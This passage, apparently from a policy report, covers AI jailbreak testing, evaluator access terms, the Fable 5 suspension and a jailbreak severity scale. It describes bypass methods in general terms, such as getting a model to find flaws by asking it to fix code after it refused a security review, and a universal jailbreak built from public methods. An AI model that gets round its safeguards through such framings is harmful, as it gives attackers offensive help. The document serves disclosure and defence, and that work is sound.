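2,000/−ln(0.05) ≈ 670 hours

This treats an hour's work by an Anthropic employee as equal to an hour's work by AISI. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours each group worked. If only 300 of the hours came from people as skilled as AISI's red team, the lower bound for such people would be about 100 hours. That would still suggest that Fable 5 was considerably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, but the public has to rely on the company that sells the model for both the hours and the result.

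The Amazon researchers' bypass was narrow, so it doesn't contradict the testers' result. But it surfaced within three days of release, after weeks of testing by groups Anthropic had chosen. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organizations access to Mythos for defensive security, so it wasn't an ordinary outsider.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after Anthropic's fix. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is meaningful because CAISI is part of the US government, which had just restricted the model. But nobody can compare it with AISI's results without knowing how many hours CAISI spent testing or how many attacks it tried.

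Anthropic has since promised the US government early access to its most important new models and their safeguards. When it fixes a significant jailbreak, it will share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. This would prevent the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5, when it couldn't check the final version. The promises don't include publishing the results, so the public might still learn about them only from Anthropic.

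### What embedded evaluators may test and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began hosting evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Most of the work these evaluators have announced is on subjects other than the safeguards, even though they can see far more than a bounty participant can.

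| Evaluator | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in a large training run; the monitors meant to catch misbehavior | OpenAI's general protocol, which includes disclosure periods |
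| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report, subject to redaction requests; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of OpenAI's announcement as alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". None of the four assignments at OpenAI includes attacking the filters that ChatGPT users encounter. METR's planned test of monitors is the closest to a jailbreak study, but it would show whether OpenAI notices a model misbehaving rather than whether it stops a user from doing so.

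Anthropic's terms for METR are less specific. A risk assessment could include attacks on Fable's filters, but the assessment that METR published in November measured how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research. The embedded evaluators at either company may not be checking its public safeguards.

The publication terms are still useful models for a safeguard contract. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can redact the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, and it listed the important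 evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

If a company made similar redactions to a jailbreak study, readers might learn that the filters were strong but not how many hours the testers had spent attacking them. A contract that lists the facts the company may not redact would prevent this.

Apollo Research has some protection against redactions meant to hide bad news. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even information that supports a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats OpenAI's agreement to them as essential.

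The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator that a filter had been off for a week. If OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and the logs were unavailable, the evaluator could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited the conclusions.

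Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, without payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. The terms ban publishing results about internal-only models. This would be a serious problem for a pre-release jailbreak test, because a company could keep the results secret by never releasing the model.

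OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they are published. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that this was one of the company's seven principles for outside assessors. A short delay makes sense for a working jailbreak but not for a failed attack, which gives the company nothing to fix.

Overall, METR has deeper access at Anthropic than the evaluators have at OpenAI. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The two companies differ less on publication, because both can remove evidence and both let evaluators disclose the removal.

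### Whether a few testers are enough

A company could argue that it doesn't need to exempt outside researchers from bans if AISI and a few other skilled teams already test its safeguards. Skill and good tools may matter more than how many testers there are. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, while none of the 183 bounty participants found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's prototype. These two systems were too different for a fair comparison, but experts also beat Anthropic's two-stage cascade after its bounty participants had failed.

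Sharing sensitive information with a small team is also safer. A company can show AISI its filter designs and its most dangerous test questions without worrying that an applicant has invented a research project to get access. Government testers may know things about real attackers that a university researcher doesn't. Because the teams meet regularly, the company can fix a flaw and have the same people try to exploit it again.

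These are strong reasons to have contracted testers but weaker reasons to rely on them alone, because a handful of teams can't test every model and subject after every update. AISI may spend a week on cyberattacks and have no time left for chemistry. A researcher with an enforcement exemption could test the chemistry filter, or repeat AISI's test to check the result.

Companies also have a lot of control over who tests them. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides who gets each assignment. CyberScoop reported that some members contribute as little as five to 10 hours a year. AISI took about that long to find one jailbreak, so those members could hardly study several filters in depth.

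A company may choose good testers but have them test the wrong things. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the cyber requests that OpenAI supplied, but if it had failed, it would still have been unclear whether those requests were representative. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria. Under its proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a report but could not put undue pressure on auditors over its conclusions.

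The paper also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to seek a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing but would also have to follow the stricter rules.

The paper proposes four assurance levels that show how far readers can trust an audit. The lowest is the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The next requires more access to non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels aren't yet feasible, according to the paper. For now, even a good contracted test depends partly on the company being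 honest about details such as which filters are running.

Timing is the other main weakness. Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model's final version shortly before release. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions and final launch candidates of o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). A launch candidate may be very close to the product, but its filters can change within weeks, as Fable 5's did.

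OpenAI has started to test more after release. For GPT-5.6, it reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and said the testing would continue during deployment. Continued testing could catch weaknesses that updates introduce. But OpenAI runs the search itself, so outsiders still don't get an independent result.

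Transformer raises the more basic objection that companies decide whether to release a model and don't have to listen to the testers. Open exemptions wouldn't solve this either, since an independent researcher has even less power than a government institute. But she can publish evidence that customers and officials might act on, if the terms she works under allow it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* supports safe harbors for both contracted audits and independent research, so it doesn't treat one as a replacement for the other. It also proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, findings from a June 2026 test of Fable 5's biology filters would have expired when Anthropic retrained the filters in August. A contracted team might have been busy with another model by then, but a researcher with a standing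 exemption could have tested the new filters the same day.

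## Reporting a working jailbreak and judging its severity

A researcher who gets past a filter has a method an attacker would want, and each further test produces more text an attacker could use. She has to prove that the method works without adding much to the danger, and then get the company to fix the filter.

### From the first success to publication

A researcher should stop prompting the model once she has enough evidence for her claim. For a universal jailbreak, that means finishing the set of questions she chose beforehand. Asking for more detail after that makes the text more dangerous and doesn't strengthen the finding.

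She should then encrypt the answers and the prompt, keep them off shared drives, and note who has seen them. The prompt needs the most care because a universal prompt can get answers to almost any question in the field, while an answer about one toxin helps only with that toxin. She should also keep the files away from AI assistants that send the files' contents to another company.

Next she has to reproduce the result. Models vary their answers at random, so a jailbreak that works once may fail the next time. Suppose hers works in 6 of 20 new chats. An employee who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report. She can prevent the report from being closed this way by stating the success rate. In its general bug bounty, Anthropic doesn't pay for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce a problem.

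Before reporting a jailbreak, a researcher should put the same questions to weaker models, ideally an open-weight model on her own computer. If a weaker model gives the same answers without a jailbreak, the jailbreak got past the filter but gives an attacker nothing new, so the company can treat it as less urgent. If no weaker model gives comparable answers, she should say so in the first lines of the report.

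Besides what a standard flaw report contains, the company needs to know how often the jailbreak works, how many hours the researcher spent on it, how the results compare with those from weaker models, and who else has the prompt. Anthropic asks researchers whose finding affects several AI services to report it separately to each organization.

She and the company should also agree on a publication date. The 90 days common in software security is long for a filter the company runs on its own computers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within 10 days, so 30 days would usually leave time for a fix and a retest. The agreement should cover what happens if the company misses the date or stops replying.

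In the retest, she should reword the prompt and add new questions, because a classifier trained on her original prompt will probably detect it. The number of attempts she needs depends on how often the jailbreak used to work. If it worked 30% of the time and hasn't been fixed, nine attempts in a row would all fail only 4% of the time, so nine failures are reasonable evidence of a fix. If it worked 5% of the time, she needs 59 failures in a row for similar evidence. She should also send a few harmless requests on the same subject to check whether the fix has increased over-refusal, and then she can publish.

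### The report that shut down Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak report that very few people had read led the US government to force a leading AI model off the market.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had gotten past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), it remained unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

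The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before it got 90 minutes' notice to withdraw the model. Both sources are anonymous, and each account favors its source's side.

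The export control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

#### The government's reasons

The order gave no details of the security concern, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. They believed the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration said the finding came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

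Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

#### Anthropic's dispute and Moussouris's reading

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It predicted that applying the Fable standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

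Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at repairing software.

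Her account is valuable because she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report. She also told The Atlantic, in an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But the facts she describes are a little more worrying than her conclusion. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to search for flaws in someone else's software, as Kahn points out. The planted flaws also test this ability better than the known ones, because the model can't have read about them during training.

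The strongest reason to think the government overreacted is that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, but Moussouris also expected other leading models to find the same bugs. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to her, her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter shows how much defenders valued the models but adds little evidence about the jailbreak.

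Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made the dispute worse. Kahn reported that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

#### The return

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with its new classifier.

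The classifier may not have been the deciding factor. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, an "attitude fix" might be enough (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had retrained its filters and promised to work more closely with the government, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

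### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a software bug

Fable's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Fixing an ordinary software bug usually has no such drawback, because customers don't need the faulty code.

Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. She also warned that other US companies were under pressure to make their filters too sensitive so that the government wouldn't single them out. She gave no figures for how much the new filters slow defenders down.

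Requests that trigger the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, which had matched Fable's results in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who repeated Amazon's tests in the app might therefore get much the same help after the fix. The classifier is more useful if it also stops people from using the technique to find flaws that only Fable could find.

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who tries a jailbreak 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. He would also trigger about 99 flags, so account enforcement has a good chance of stopping him. Anthropic adds that any information he gets may not be detailed enough to help him.

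A filter learns from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. CNAS explains that better examples make the line more accurate, but that no model draws it correctly in every case. Retraining a filter on one jailbreak mostly improves it against similar prompts, but people can reword a request in countless ways.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long it takes to find a prompt that works. One filter might withstand experts for six hours and another for thousands of hours, and companies can still do a great deal to increase that time.

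Defending against known methods one at a time isn't enough either. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, an independent researcher describes a universal jailbreak that combined methods that had been public for years. The researcher tested it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 questions about weapons and cyberattacks. On the nine most vulnerable models, it got fully harmful answers to between 84% and 100% of the questions.

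A company that hosts its own model can update the filters for every user at once, while customers of traditional software can take months to install a patch. Developers of open-weight models can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Because companies can't prevent every jailbreak, they need a way to decide which ones to fix first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and scores each one on four axes.

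| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the method into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
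| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the method? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

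The company can use its judgment to raise the calculated severity level but never to lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if the jailbroken model has found a critical flaw in widely used software.

One of Anthropic's examples involves Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes, even if the method is public and works on the first try. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the same jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability then and been rated higher.

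At the other end of the scale, a public prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks counts as CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0. Officials who thought it unlocked abilities unique to Mythos would have scored it much higher. Both sides could have used the scale to decide which test to run first, though it wouldn't have settled their disagreement. In June, the government issued its order before the two sides had agreed on any such comparison.

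#### Weaknesses of the draft

If a trusted researcher keeps a jailbreak secret, its discoverability score can fall to zero, even if other people could easily find it. The independent researcher's universal jailbreak took two or three hours to get working on the first model. Pliny, the jailbreaker who claimed to have beaten Fable 5, separately developed and published a similar one. The score should therefore reflect how long a method took to find as well as who knows about it.

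Capability gain depends on what else is available to the attacker, including other companies' models. If a rival's poorly protected model gives the same dangerous answers, a jailbreak can score zero even though both companies' filters have failed. The low score is a reasonable measure of urgency, because the attacker could use the rival's model instead. But if every company followed this reasoning, none would have much reason to fix its filter first.

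Resilient Cyber points out that the scale also ignores how people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Similarly, CVSS scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw, and the US government has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own product also has a conflict of interest. The floor prevents it from lowering a score later, but it can still choose a capability gain of zero at the start. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organization to maintain the scale. Its author helped found one possible alternative, a scoring system run by the security nonprofit OWASP, so he isn't neutral about who should do the work.

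CNAS proposes that the government rate severity, using four criteria that differ slightly from Anthropic's. One criterion, depth, separates jailbreaks that work on a single message from those that work in long conversations or over many steps by an agent. This distinction matters for cases like the AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which the institute extended within days from single messages to multi-step agent tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for that change.

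A researcher can use the draft without accepting the company's rating of her finding. If she reports her own evidence on each axis, such as which weaker models she tried and how many attempts she needed, outsiders can check that rating.

### When a report can take a product off the market

Researchers who report a jailbreak normally expect a fix, a payment or no reply. Amazon's report led to the suspension of a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. CNAS describes the suspension as the first time the US had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

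A researcher has little control over what officials do once they have her report, so it usually makes sense to tell the company first and give it a short deadline. If the company dismisses a serious finding, she can reasonably go to CAISI or the AI Security Institute. The officials who acted against Fable believed they were dealing with a company that had dismissed a serious finding.

Her wording also matters more. "We jailbroke Fable 5" could describe anything from a harmless coding answer to a universal method for planning cyberattacks. The first paragraph of a report should state what the model did, how many kinds of request the method works on and which weaker models can do the same, so that an official who reads nothing else has the facts needed to judge the jailbreak.

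The suspension could also make companies more reluctant to authorize outside testing, because they might now lose a major product over even a narrow finding. Or companies might welcome more testers, so that they hear about jailbreaks before the government does. Either way, a contract or safe harbor should specify when a researcher may contact the authorities, and it shouldn't forbid her to report a serious danger.

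Other people's research can also suffer. The suspension interrupted tests of Fable by 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for AI flaws. 0DIN had found 11 working jailbreaks by then, compared with 91 in Opus 4.8, according to its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. The company treats 11 as a minimum because it had to stop early. It blamed the suspension on Pliny's viral post, although Anthropic traced the government's order to Amazon's report.

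CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to set up a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. The two would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity before choosing a response, which could range from a patch to cutting off public access. In the Fable case, the comparison with weaker models would then have come before the order. But CNAS also wants the process to authorize public disclosure. If that applied to independent researchers, officials could delay the publication of findings that embarrassed a company or the government. The process would therefore need a deadline like the one in the EU Code of Practice.

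### Publishing early or waiting

In September 2025, the independent researcher with the universal jailbreak discovered that a prompt from a safety project could easily become a jailbreak. The researcher dropped a plan to release the project's code and began contacting the affected companies. Some had no clear channel for such reports, and others imposed restrictions that made it hard to coordinate with the other companies. Some companies fixed the problem, but others kept releasing new models that were vulnerable.

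The researcher eventually published each model's results and a general description of the jailbreak, without the prompt. AI safety institutes and affected companies can ask for a fuller version. In the published results, three newer Anthropic models resisted the jailbreak completely, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, running without extended reasoning, answered 26 of 29 questions about cyberattacks. Customers and officials can use that comparison to press the slower companies, and it gives attackers much less help than the prompt would.

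Keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public only until attackers learn the method. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker finds the same jailbreak independently. The chance that at least one has found it is then 10% after a month and 72% after a year. Waiting a month for a fix is reasonable, but waiting a year is hard to justify if the company isn't working on one.

The case for publishing a working method early is weaker for jailbreaks than for software bugs. People who learn of a software bug can often protect themselves by installing a patch or turning the program off. Reading a jailbreak prompt wouldn't protect the possible victims of a biological weapon, who may never have used the chatbot. Publishing the prompt before a fix would therefore help attackers more than anyone else.

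If a researcher withholds her method, readers can't check her claim. Even publishing examples may not settle the matter, as Pliny's dispute with Anthropic showed. She can let a government institute or another trusted tester reproduce the result and confirm it publicly. She can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt that doesn't reveal its contents. If she later releases the prompt, anyone can confirm that she had it when she published the hash, although the hash doesn't prove that the prompt worked.

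If the jailbreak affects several companies, they should all get the same deadline, since one company's announcement could alert attackers that the others are vulnerable. A company that is close to finishing a fix for a severe jailbreak has a good case for an extension. If a company hasn't replied after 30 days, the researcher should send the full report to a government institute and publish the model's name, the test dates, the success rate and the fact that the company didn't respond. She should keep the prompt private for as long as it still works on any widely used model.
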